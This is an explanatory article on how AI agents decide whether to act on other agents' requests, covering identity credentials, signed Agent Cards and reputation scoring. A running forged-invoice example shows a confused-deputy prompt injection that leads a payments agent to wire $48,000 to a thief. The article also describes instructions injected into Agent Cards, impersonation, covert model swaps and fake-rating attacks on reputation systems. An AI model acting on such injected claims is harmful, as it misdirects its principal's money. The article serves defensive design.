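# Trust between AI agents: identity, past behaviour and checks of intent

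## How one AI agent comes to act on another's request

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and exchanging messages. A tool is an outside function the program can use, such as a database search, a calendar or a bank transfer. The agent works in a loop in which the model reads its instructions and anything that has arrived since the last step, then writes what to do next. The surrounding software carries this out and returns the result to the model as text. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

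In a multi-agent network, several AI agents divide a job. *Trustworthy Agent Network* (Yao, Yao et al., 2026) gives the example of a planner, a coder, a reviewer and a deployer that exchange information and delegate subtasks without continuous human supervision. The arrangement is attractive because agents can specialise and work in parallel. It also means that an agent gets much of its work from other agents and has to decide which of their requests to act on. The subject of trust between agents is what should justify that decision.

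A company might run two agents. A purchasing agent orders parts, reads suppliers' invoices and requests payments, and a payments agent with access to the company's bank account makes them. Over some months the purchasing agent has sent 300 requests, all small and correct. Then it receives a forged invoice that names a real supplier, lists goods the company does buy, and gives details of a "new" bank account. The purchasing agent accepts the invoice as real and asks the payments agent to send $48,000 to that account. If the payments agent complies, the money will go to a thief, even though nobody has stolen the purchasing agent's credentials and it is not trying to cheat anyone. Yao and colleagues illustrate their paper with a similar message, an urgent instruction to wire $480,000 to a vendor's updated account that says the chief financial officer has already approved the payment.

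### The path of a request

Together, two open standards can carry such a request from start to finish. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026). The A2A project gives the example of a repair shop, where the mechanic agent runs its diagnostic scanner through MCP and asks the parts supplier's agent about stock through A2A. Both standards have spread quickly. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of MCP's developer kits at over 400 million a month.

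The first step is discovery. An agent that accepts work publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent, its skills, how to reach it and which credentials it requires. The purchasing agent can fetch the card from a fixed address on the other agent's domain or find it in a catalogue, or its developers can supply it in advance. Each skill on the card has a name, a description, some tags and perhaps a few examples. Ghumare points out in the guide's second part that the protocol gives none of these a formal meaning, so either a language model reads the card to match a task to an agent, or developers write a routing table to do it.

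The sender's software then connects to the receiving server. It picks the first interface on the card that it supports, should check the server's certificate, and attaches credentials that it obtained beforehand through some other channel. Under the A2A specification, the server must authenticate every incoming request, which means establishing who sent it. The server then authorizes the request by deciding which actions that sender may cause. The specification leaves the rules for authorization to whoever runs the server.

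The message has an identifier, a role and one or more parts, each holding text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. A message from the requesting side has the role "user", whether a person or another agent wrote it. The message format has no standard field for the operation the sender wants or for the purpose of the request. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, points out in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that the card lists skills by name but the request does not include the name, so the receiver has to infer the skill from free text. A2A also treats every agent as opaque, so neither side sees the other's memory, tools or plans. The payments agent therefore sees the invoice only if the purchasing agent attaches it.

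When a message arrives, the receiving software usually opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and status, and passes the message to the model. In a sample server that Ghumare reproduces, a single line of code passes the model only the text of the message. The authentication result stays in the software, in keeping with the specification, which handles identity "at the protocol layer". A careful developer can add a line that gives the model the sender's verified identity. Otherwise, the model's only information about the sender is what the message contains.

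If the model decides to pay, it writes out the name of a tool and its arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which a host application runs the model and enforces permissions, a client inside the host connects to exactly one server, and the server offers the tools. The protocol's documentation calls these tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own understanding of the context. A call needs to contain very little. A sample that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with its July release names the tool ("search"), supplies an argument ("otters"), and gives the name and version of the calling application. A payment call would look similar, with an amount and an account number as its arguments.

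MCP servers receive only the context they need, not the whole conversation. This is sensible for privacy, but in the payment case it means the bank tool receives a sum and an account number, with no information about the invoice or the agent that read it. Both protocols allow a person to step in. An A2A agent can reject a task or pause it to ask for authorization, and the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. However, a person whose confirmation screen shows only a familiar supplier and an amount has little more information than the bank tool. Unless the company adds its own check, the model's interpretation of the request is the only step that deals with its meaning.

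### Instructions and data in the same text

Language models do not separate instructions from data as firmly as conventional programs can, which is a well-known weakness when one agent reads another's request. A conventional program can keep its commands and data in separate channels, so that a customer's surname never runs as a database command. A language model produces its output from a single sequence of text, which may include the developer's instructions, the other agent's message, the contents of an invoice and the output of a tool. Markers show where each piece came from, and developers train models to give some sources more weight than others, but this weighting is a learned tendency and can fail.

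In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Hu and Rong's *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (2025) argues that if one agent can trick another into abandoning its intended policy, any trust scheme that assumes agents will keep to their training or rules is vulnerable. The attacker's text can reach an agent before either side has sent a message. Ghumare relays a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks about Agent Cards, which agents read when looking for a partner, whose descriptions and example prompts contain injected instructions.

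The forged invoice is harder to classify than the usual example, a hidden line that orders the agent to ignore its instructions. Every honest invoice contains a sentence such as "remit payment to the account below". This is phrased as a command, but the important part is the implied claim that the account belongs to the supplier. A careful clerk would phone the supplier to check a change of account, but an agent whose job is to get invoices paid has every reason to treat the sentence as its next step. The forger needs no trick wording, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands may find none.

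The purchasing agent then passes the claim on in its own words. The payments agent receives the new account number in a well-formed request from an authenticated agent, and may never see the forged document. Yao and colleagues list this pattern among the failures specific to networks. A malicious input travels through benign agents and triggers a harmful action by an agent with more privileges. Security engineers have long called this general problem the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that another party tricks into misusing it.

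### Four questions about one request

The payments agent could check who sent the request, how that sender has behaved so far, what actions the sender is allowed to trigger, and whether the request serves the two agents' shared goal. That goal is to pay the company's real debts to its real suppliers.

In the example, the first three answers are favourable and only the question about the goal gets a no. The purchasing agent's credentials prove that it sent the request. Its interaction history, the record of its earlier dealings and how they turned out, shows 300 requests without a fault. Suppose also that the company allows it to request payments to approved suppliers. The supplier on the invoice is approved, so the request is within the agent's authority, unless the company has restricted the permission to known account numbers or smaller sums.

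The answers can differ because they rest on different evidence. A cryptographic key shows who signed a request, but its holder can sign a mistaken one. A history covers past requests whose outcomes are known, and a permission is a rule that somebody wrote before this invoice existed. To find out whether the payment serves the company, the payments agent would need to check whether the goods arrived and whether the supplier confirms the new account when contacted through a channel the forger does not control.

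A request can raise doubts about identity, past behaviour, authority or purpose without raising all of them. If an unknown sender with no proven identity or record warns that an account is fraudulent, the payments agent would still be wise to hold the payment. A purchasing agent installed this morning has no history but may send a sound request, while one with an excellent history of ordering parts still should not change the payroll. Paying a genuine invoice a second time can be within the authority of everyone involved, even though nobody wants it paid twice.

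AGNTCY makes part of this separation explicit by noting that authentication establishes which agent is calling but reveals little about what a particular task entitles it to do. Yao and colleagues go further, writing that protocols secure "syntax, not semantics", since a well-formed and correctly attributed message can still contain an unsafe instruction, and an authorized agent can do harm without exceeding its privileges. Their position paper does not measure how often this happens, but one case like the $48,000 payment is enough to show that a request from a known and permitted sender is not necessarily sound.

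Ordinary software can easily keep an agent's identity, record and authority separate because it stores them in different places, such as a certificate, a log and a policy file. A language model may receive them all as sentences. For example, one message may contain a claim of identity ("This is the purchasing agent"), a claim about past behaviour ("we have handled hundreds of these"), a claim of authority ("finance has approved it") and the only fact on which the payment really depends ("the supplier has changed banks"). The model may treat any of these claims as proof. It may also recognise the sender correctly and, as a result, check the bank details less carefully than it would for a stranger.

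### Four views of what justifies acting

Hu and Rong, of Oxford and NYU Shanghai, compared how agent protocols establish trust and sorted the methods into six models. The table relates each model to the questions above and to the forged invoice.

| Trust model | What the receiver relies on | Question it helps to answer | Effect on the $48,000 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's own description of itself, such as an Agent Card | Who sent this? | None: the description is accurate |
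| Brief | Signed credentials, often from a third party | Who sent this? | None: the credentials are valid |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what an agent did or computed | Who sent this, and did it do what it reports? | Confirms that the purchasing agent made the request |
| Stake | Collateral that the agent forfeits for misconduct | None directly; it gives the sender a reason to behave | Little: the sender believes the invoice |
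| Reputation | Feedback on earlier dealings | How has the sender behaved? | Favours payment |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what an agent can do | What may the sender cause? | Blocks it only if the limits cover new accounts or large sums |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single trust model is enough. They would require Proof and Stake before high-impact actions, use credentials for discovery and accountability, and let reputation influence the choice of partner but never waive a safety check. They treat hard limits on what an agent can do as non-negotiable. They analysed designs and did not test running agents, so their comparison can show where a mechanism has a gap but not how often the gap matters.

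Three of the four main views about acting on another agent's request fit into this scheme. The first relies on proof of identity and draws on Claim, Brief and part of Proof. Acting on a request because of who sent it, or seems to have sent it, is called identity-based acceptance. The second relies on a good record, often condensed into a reputation score, a number used to predict an agent's conduct from its past interactions. The third relies on narrow limits. It depends less on the sender's character, because an agent may be mistaken or even hostile as long as nothing it can set in motion does much damage.

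The remaining view is that requests need semantic validation, a check of whether what is requested, in its context, serves the shared goal. None of the six models is such a check, though Hu and Rong come close to the idea twice. They say that limits cannot neutralise harmful content sent through a permitted channel unless the content is also checked. They also note that under the Agent Payments Protocol, a signed mandate records what a user has authorised but does not guarantee that the agent's reasoning is sound. For the payments agent, semantic validation would mean comparing the account with the one on file and asking why it had changed. But if a language model does the checking, the company is relying on the same kind of reading that failed to catch the forged invoice.

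## The case for proving who sent the request

People who put proof of identity first argue that the other safeguards depend on it. A company has to know which requests came from its purchasing agent before it can limit what the agent does, count how many of its requests turned out well, assign blame, or cut the agent off if it goes wrong. A name on a request is of little use for this if anyone else can use the same name.

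*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the fullest official statement of the case. It criticises common shortcuts. Many developers give an agent a static API key, a secret string that gives access to a service to anyone who presents it. Others let the agent use an employee's account, so the log shows the agent's payments as the employee's. Either way, the company loses non-repudiation, the ability to show afterwards that a particular party did something, which matters most for financial transactions and health records.

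These shortcuts are common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. Gravitee sells tools for managing such access, so it benefits if the problem looks widespread, but NIST describes the same practices based on public comments.

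Suppose the purchasing agent shares one key with a travel agent and a facilities agent. When the $48,000 payment goes wrong, the log shows only the key, so nobody can tell which agent made the request or trace it back to the invoice. Cancelling the key stops all three agents. The 300 good requests are logged under the shared key, so they cannot count towards any one agent's record. The key also has to carry every permission that any of the three needs, so the travel agent can request supplier payments.

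An agent that knows others only by their display names will also accept anyone who copies a name. This trick has already worked against a running agent. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares an unsigned Agent Card to a business card, because anyone can print one that says "doctor". If a malicious program publishes a card under the payments agent's name, the purchasing agent may send it requests containing the suppliers' details. Both the sender and the receiver therefore need to prove their identities.

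### One request, from key pair to revocation

In a properly authenticated exchange, each agent's software first generates a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. The software uses the private key to sign data, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data but cannot produce a new one. An issuer that the company trusts then signs a certificate, a short document that links the public key to a name and has an expiry date.

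When the payments agent signs its Agent Card using Red Hat's procedure, its software first writes the card in a standard form, with fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, because two copies that differ only in layout would otherwise need different signatures. The software then signs this text and puts the signature and the chain of certificates inside the card. The purchasing agent's software rebuilds the standard form, checks the signature, follows the certificates up to an issuer on its trusted list and reads the signer's name. The check fails if anyone has changed a character since the signing, such as a letter in the address for payment requests.

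The two servers then open an encrypted connection using mutual TLS, in which each shows a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. On the ordinary web, only the server does this. Mutual TLS establishes only who is at each end of that connection. Otsuka and colleagues point out that if the request passes through a gateway, the original caller's identity is not carried past the first hop.

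A token that travels with the request can fill this gap. Anyone who holds a simple token can use it. Under a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the issuer ties the token to the purchasing agent's public key, and the agent signs each request with its private key. The payments server checks both the token and the signature, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key. Under a related draft for requests that cross several services, the agent signs the type of request, its address, a timestamp and a number used only once, but not the body of the message. Unless the system signs the body as well, only the encrypted connections along the way protect the amount and the account number from tampering.

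Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful. NIST notes that organisations commonly run agents for short periods without realising that the agents' credentials should be just as short-lived. Revocation covers the time before expiry. If the company discovers at ten in the morning that the purchasing agent is acting on forged invoices, and the agent's token runs until six, a server that checks only the expiry time will keep accepting the token until then. The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol lets the issuer notify every subscribed service as soon as it withdraws access. This could prevent a second payment, though it would not recover the first $48,000, and it works only because the purchasing agent has its own credential to cancel.

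### Tying the name to a running program

Every scheme of this kind must identify an agent before giving it a certificate. If the purchasing agent has to prove its identity with a password, an attacker can steal the password and obtain the agent's certificate. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for identifying workloads, meaning running processes, containers or services. Its reference software, SPIRE, avoids the password by inspecting the program requesting the certificate.

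SPIRE runs a helper on each machine. When a process requests a certificate, the helper looks up facts such as the user account it runs under, the digest (a short fingerprint) of its container image and the cloud provider's data about the machine. SPIRE issues the certificate only if these match the facts registered for the name on it, so a rogue process on the same machine cannot obtain it just by asking. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE in production, together with the token standards.

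SPIFFE identifies the program but has no built-in link to the Agent Card, where other agents read what the program does. Red Hat's engineers are adding one in Kagenti, open-source software that manages agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Kagenti uses the Kubernetes namespace and service account to work out which identity may serve a given card. At deployment, a helper program fetches a certificate from SPIRE and signs the card with it. Kagenti then verifies the certificate and checks that the name in it matches the expected identity. A look-alike that copies the payments agent's card word for word but runs under another service account fails this check.

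If a card fails the check in audit mode, Kagenti logs a warning but continues to trust the card, which lets a company adopt the check gradually. In strict mode, it marks the card as untrusted and, if network enforcement is on, isolates the workload. Only strict mode would stop an impostor. Red Hat says neither mode protects against an attacker who breaks into the build system and puts an altered card into the genuine workload. The check will still pass because the workload is genuine. The engineers are exploring signatures made at build time to address this. Detailed rules about which callers may reach which agent are still to come, and the work is not yet part of a supported product.

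### Agents with no issuer in common

Kagenti can rely on one organisation to control both the cluster and the certificate issuer, but an outside supplier's agent has no certificate from that issuer. Decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, let an agent create its own identifier from a public key without anyone's permission. The identifier leads to a document listing the agent's public keys and addresses. The agent proves that the identifier is its own by signing a fresh challenge from the other side.

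A valid signature proves that the sender controls a key but gives no reason to trust the sender. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost. An unfamiliar agent therefore also needs a verifiable credential, which is a claim about the agent that an issuer has signed and that the agent can present to others. For example, a trade registry might sign a statement that an identifier belongs to a particular supplier's sales agent. A payments agent can check the registry's signature, but it still has to decide whether to believe the registry. Decentralised identifiers remove the need for a central office to hand out names, but somebody credible still has to vouch for the holder.

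AGNTCY's identity scheme supports this combination. Each agent, tool server or whole multi-agent system has a unique identifier, a record that lets others look it up and verify it, and one or more Agent Badges, which are verifiable credentials describing it. The identifier can be a DID, an account with a provider such as Okta or Microsoft, or an Agent Card at A2A's fixed address. This choice should make adoption easier, but an account in an employer's system and a self-published card give a stranger very different reasons for confidence.

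Ramil and colleagues consider a key insufficient to identify an agent, because an operator could register a valid DID, earn a good reputation and then secretly replace the model with a malicious one. They propose adding a fingerprint of the model, measurements of its behaviour and a signed, time-limited delegation from a human owner. Software then compares the agent's behaviour with the specifications in its documents. If the documents specify answers in under 200 milliseconds and the agent takes 220, the software flags the discrepancy, though Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that a busy server can cause the same delay. The proposal does not use special hardware that could attest which model is running, so it relies on behaviour to detect a swap and would miss a substitute that matched the measured figures closely enough.

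### What the name refers to

Unlike a passport, which refers to one body that its holder cannot exchange, an agent's credential may refer to any of several things. Otsuka and colleagues separate four that people often treat as one. The last column of the table applies their distinction to the purchasing agent.

| Kind of identity | What it refers to | Usual evidence | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
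| Model | The trained weights and architecture | Model card, hash of the weights | New instructions or new tools |
| Agent | One configuration, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tools | Agent Card, hash of the system prompt | An invoice that steers the agent while it works |
| Workload | One running process or container | SPIFFE certificate | A new model behind an outside service that the process calls |
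| Delegated | What a person or organisation has authorised | Access token | Any change to the agent while the grant lasts |

Suppose the purchasing agent's system prompt includes an instruction to query every change of bank details. In March someone shortens the prompt and drops that line. In April a developer adds a tool that opens email attachments, and in May the model's provider replaces the model with a newer version. The agent that requests $48,000 in June differs in important ways from the one that earned the good record, yet it may have kept renewing its certificate without difficulty. Whether SPIRE detects these changes depends on where they are made. The digest of a container image covers a prompt stored inside the image, but not a prompt kept in a database or a model that runs on another company's servers.

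Engineers can narrow the gap by tying the identity to a specific model and software version. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that writes a hash of the model's parameters and the software version into the DID document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. Every update therefore requires a new identity, and a company that rents its model may not have access to the parameters needed to compute the hash.

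Such a hash does not help when only the text in front of the agent changes. After a prompt injection, the token is still correctly signed and the model still matches its hash, but the agent is following an attacker's instructions. Copying is a separate problem, because hundreds of instances can run at once and present the same credential, which one person cannot do with a passport. Hardware that ties a credential to one protected environment makes copying harder, but Otsuka and colleagues do not think it rules copying out.

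### What a signature on the $48,000 request proves

Suppose the purchasing agent signs the whole request, including the amount and the account number, and the payments server finds the signature valid. The signature shows that someone who controls the agent's private key signed the request and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate from a trusted issuer, if it is in date and has not been revoked, ties that key to the agent's name. The timestamp and one-time number show that the request is not an old one sent again. With SPIFFE, the certificate also shows that the process matched its registered description at the time of issue.

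None of this shows that the supplier wrote the invoice, that the account belongs to the supplier or that anyone in finance wants the payment. It also doesn't rule out a stolen key. An audit log can mislead its readers even when every entry is accurate. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes a scenario in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit logs.

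Defenders of identity checks reply that other safeguards depend on them and that they were never meant to be sufficient alone. NIST calls identity a foundation and, in the same post, asks for narrow permissions and restraint in relying on human approval. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry guide, explicitly excludes content safety from its scope. Otsuka and colleagues are much more critical of current systems, but they also call a valid credential necessary but not sufficient. They list verifying an agent's purpose as a separate unsolved problem, which they call the semantic intent gap.

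The reply is fair, and the forged invoice supports it. The forger impersonated the supplier, and the company authenticated only the last sender in the chain, not the source of the bank details. If the supplier had signed its invoices with a key that the company already knew, the purchasing agent could have rejected the forgery without judging its contents. But signed invoices would help only with suppliers that use them, and a thief who had broken into the supplier's signing system would still succeed.

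Stronger authentication could also make a hijacked purchasing agent more dangerous, if the payments agent checks verified senders less carefully.

### Where the standards stand

A company can already do much of this internally. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and its companion work on tokens as production-ready for authentication, and OAuth 2.0, MCP and A2A as partial solutions. OAuth, the common standard for granting an application limited access, works well for a single grant but has no established way to carry proof of authority through several agents. A2A allows signed cards but leaves decisions about identity to other protocols. The older sign-on standard SAML fails because it assumes a person at a browser. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force is an attempt to combine existing standards for agents, but in April 2026 its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

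NIST's own project is at an early stage. In February 2026 NIST asked the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), what information an agent's identity must include, whether that information should be fixed or change with the task, and how to issue, update and revoke keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. The guidelines apply to cloud systems generally. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026).

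Booth's post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October. In November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still listed the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description yet to come. *Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that NIST's proposed demonstration concerns agents in enterprise settings.

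Identity is harder to establish between organisations, and harder still with the public. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST in March that the identity layer agents depend on "is still maturing in its use and deployment". *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government has no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity. A shop that deals with consumers' agents has little control over how those agents identify themselves, and if a customer has given an agent a password, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO standards body is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes that work as in its early phases.

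## The case for trusting agents on their record

Two suppliers' agents can hold equally good certificates while one ships the right parts on time and the other bills for parts that never arrive. A company that has dealt with both knows which one is reliable, and people who favour reputation argue that this knowledge is a better reason to act on an agent's request than its name is. Since A2A agents cannot see one another's internal workings, an agent's conduct may be all that its partners can observe. Unlike a certificate, a record can also change after every dealing to reflect how the agent behaved.

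Records also give agents a reason to behave well. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007), who surveyed trust and reputation systems, call this incentive a natural side effect of letting parties rate each other. With AI agents, it works mainly through the owners, who lose business when an agent's score falls and can repair or withdraw the agent. The incentive matters most between strangers. As Jøsang and Ismail (2002) pointed out in *The Beta Reputation System*, online traders often cannot tell which country's courts have jurisdiction, and going to court may cost more than the contract is worth.

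### From past dealings to a score

Jøsang and Ismail compute a score from the number of dealings that went well and the number that went badly:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The result estimates the chance that the next dealing will go well. The formula assumes that, before any dealings, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so an agent with no history scores 1/2. Seven good dealings and one bad one give 8/10. A long perfect record scores higher than a short one. The purchasing agent's 300 clean requests give 301/302, or about 0.997, while three clean requests give 4/5.

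A long record also makes the score slow to react. If the purchasing agent's next request goes wrong, its score falls only to 301/303, or about 0.993. Jøsang and Ismail offer a forgetting factor for agents whose behaviour may change. Before adding each new outcome, the software multiplies the old totals by a number between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a flawless agent's total of good outcomes levels off at 10, so its score never rises above 11/12 (about 0.917), and one failure then cuts it to 10/12 (about 0.833). The drawback is that 300 clean requests raise the score hardly more than 50 do. The software can also give larger transactions more weight, which stops an agent from building a high score on trivial sales.

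### Using other agents' experience

A company that meets a supplier's agent for the first time has no past dealings with it to judge by. It can ask other agents about their dealings, but it has to decide whose opinions to believe. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, addresses this problem in file-sharing networks, where some users distributed fake files. The algorithm weights each opinion by the score of the user who gives it. Those scores depend on other users' opinions, so the algorithm recalculates them until they stabilize.

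For each partner, an agent subtracts its bad dealings from its good ones and counts any negative result as zero. It then divides by its total across all partners, so that its opinions add up to 1 and it cannot gain influence by handing out enormous ratings. If C is the table of these opinions and t is the list of current scores, each round computes:

next t = (1 − a) Cᵀt + a p

The first term passes each agent's score on to the agents it rates, in proportion to how highly it rates them. The list p contains a few agents that the network's designers trust from the start, and a is the share of all trust that goes back to them in every round.

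Suppose the designers trust only the payments agent, and a is 0.2. The payments agent has given eight good ratings to a supplier's agent and two to a courier's agent, so its opinions of them are 0.8 and 0.2. The supplier's agent has given five good ratings to each of the other two, and the courier's agent has rated only the payments agent.

| Round | Payments agent | Supplier's agent | Courier's agent |
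|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.640 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.584 | 0.128 | 0.288 |
| Settled | 0.486 | 0.311 | 0.202 |

In round 2, the payments agent gets 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.640 + 1 × 0.160) + 0.2 = 0.584. The courier's agent ends with about two-thirds of the supplier's score, although the payments agent rated it only a quarter as highly as the supplier's agent, because the supplier's agent also rates it well. These scores are shares of a fixed total, so they rank agents, but a score of 0.311 is not a probability of good conduct. The method also treats a partner with a bad history the same as one with no history.

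Kamvar and colleagues tested the method in simulations. When 40% of peers colluded to spread fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake without the scores and about 10% with them. Mistakes by honest users alone would have made 5% of downloads bad.

### A current design for company agents

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification from May, gives every agent a score from 0 to 1000. A new agent starts at 500, in the "standard" tier. It becomes "trusted" at 700 and a "verified partner" at 900. Policy compliance and security each make up 25% of the score, output quality makes up 20%, and resource efficiency and cooperation with other agents make up 15% each. By default, each new signal moves the relevant measure a tenth of the way towards the signal's value.

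An agent loses 100 points for a failure of full severity. Agents linked to it by past dealings, up to two steps away, lose smaller amounts, so the payments agent could lose points for the purchasing agent's mistake. This gives owners a reason to choose partners carefully, though it also punishes agents that did nothing wrong.

Scores also decay, by default at two points for every hour without a positive signal. Decay makes sense for an agent whose last good work was a year ago, but it can penalize a new one. An agent at 500 that gets no positive signal for a little over four days drops below 300, and the default settings then revoke its credentials. A payroll agent that runs once a month could lose its access between its first and second jobs.

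Microsoft also puts a ceiling on the scores of agents that other agents create. If a parent sets its sub-agent's ceiling at 600, the sub-agent's score can't rise above 600, even when its work would earn 800. No sub-agent can have a higher ceiling than its parent, which stops an agent from escaping its own limit by creating a new sub-agent. The ceiling does not apply to a new agent that a person registers directly.

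### Mistakes and lies in the record

All these calculations assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose the payments agent sends the $48,000 to the forger's account. The transfer goes through and nobody complains, so the log may count it as the purchasing agent's 301st success until the real supplier reports that it hasn't been paid. A company can avoid this by counting a payment as a success only after the supplier confirms receiving it. A new agent would then need weeks longer to earn a good score, even if all its work was sound.

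Some errors are deliberate. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. An agent can also lie about its own standing. In the AgentMesh handshake, the responding agent reports its own trust score. The other agent must check the signature and whether the score is high enough, but it isn't required to compare the score with a stored record.

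One remedy for false ratings is to weight each rating by the rater's reputation. In Jøsang and Ismail's examples, praise counts almost in full if the rater has 1,000 good reports and not at all if the rater has none. This disadvantages honest newcomers, whose warnings about a dishonest partner would also be ignored.

Discounting does not catch liars who behave well in everything else. Kamvar and colleagues simulated "spies" that handed out only genuine files and used the reputation this earned to vouch for accomplices that handed out fakes. With 500 genuine uploads, the spies and their accomplices got about 5,000 fake files downloaded. When each malicious peer handed out a mix of genuine and fake files, the same number of genuine uploads led to only about 2,500 fake downloads.

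Measurements leave less room for opinion. *Semantic Chain-of-Trust* (Zhu, Wang and Niyato, 2025) describes language-model agents that grade possible partners from logs of response time, speed and accuracy, and re-check them more often if their performance is declining. But much of this data comes from other devices, and a dishonest device could report false figures.

### A public record in use

ERC-8004 is a standard for publishing agents' identities and ratings on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) wrote its first draft so that agents from different organisations could deal with each other "without pre-existing trust". It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and by mid-May it had more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings across three blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and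 colleagues, 2026) examines the ratings from all three.

| Finding | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that cite neither a payment nor a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Typical cost of lifting an agent's average past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers that show signs of common control | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers' are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

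Even honest ratings are hard to use because developers choose their own labels and scales. Some enter marks out of 5, others marks out of 100, and some enter revenue in dollars. The contract that stores the ratings can return a plain average and sets almost no limit on their size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. A median would resist this attack until about half the ratings were false. Capping ratings at 100 would also block the attack, but the typical agent has so few ratings that a single extra 100 would still lift its average past 90.

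The standard's designers did not intend the plain average to measure trust. They expected users to choose which reviewers to count, and other services to rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that this second layer did not yet exist. The blockchain does not make up for this, because it preserves false ratings along with true ones. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that a blockchain cannot determine whether information is true.

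In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David studied the Ethereum data up to 9 June and found that more active agents tended to have higher adjusted reputations. This could mean that good agents attract more work, or that busy owners promote their agents harder.

An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required the rated agent to sign a permission before a client could leave a rating, so an agent could withhold permission from clients it expected to complain. The contracts now in use drop this requirement and bar only an agent's owner and operators from rating it. This lets anyone else attack an honest newcomer's score for less than a cent on two of the three blockchains.

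Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or a confirmed task. This would remove nearly all the present ratings, and a new agent would have to find a paying client before it could earn its first rating. A determined owner could still pay their own agent from a second account, get most of the money back and leave a glowing review.

### Many names for one party

In a Sybil attack, which the computer scientist John Douceur described in 2002, one party runs many identities that appear independent. An owner barred from rating its own agent can create a hundred accounts and rate it from those. Xiong and colleagues looked for such attacks by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. A common source is a strong clue but not proof, since one service may fund accounts for many unrelated customers. Among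 agents that also had other ratings, the flagged reviews typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

The sums were still small. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace, and they did not investigate whether false scores had caused losses. But *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a score does not limit how much a buyer may risk by relying on it. An agent that treats a score of 90 out of 100 as permission to pay might send $48,000.

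EigenTrust partly protects against fake reviewers. An identity that no trusted agent has rated scores zero, so its praise doesn't count, however many such identities an attacker creates. Honest newcomers also start at zero, so Kamvar and colleagues reserve 10% of download choices for peers with that score. An attacker can fill this group with fake identities that each deliver one bad file and disappear. Honest newcomers would then be so outnumbered that they would almost never get a chance to prove themselves.

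Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new identity harder to obtain, for example by requiring the applicant to solve a puzzle that a computer cannot. That would not help in a network whose legitimate members are computer programs. A deposit or fee would work on programs, but it would burden a small firm with one agent more than a large firm.

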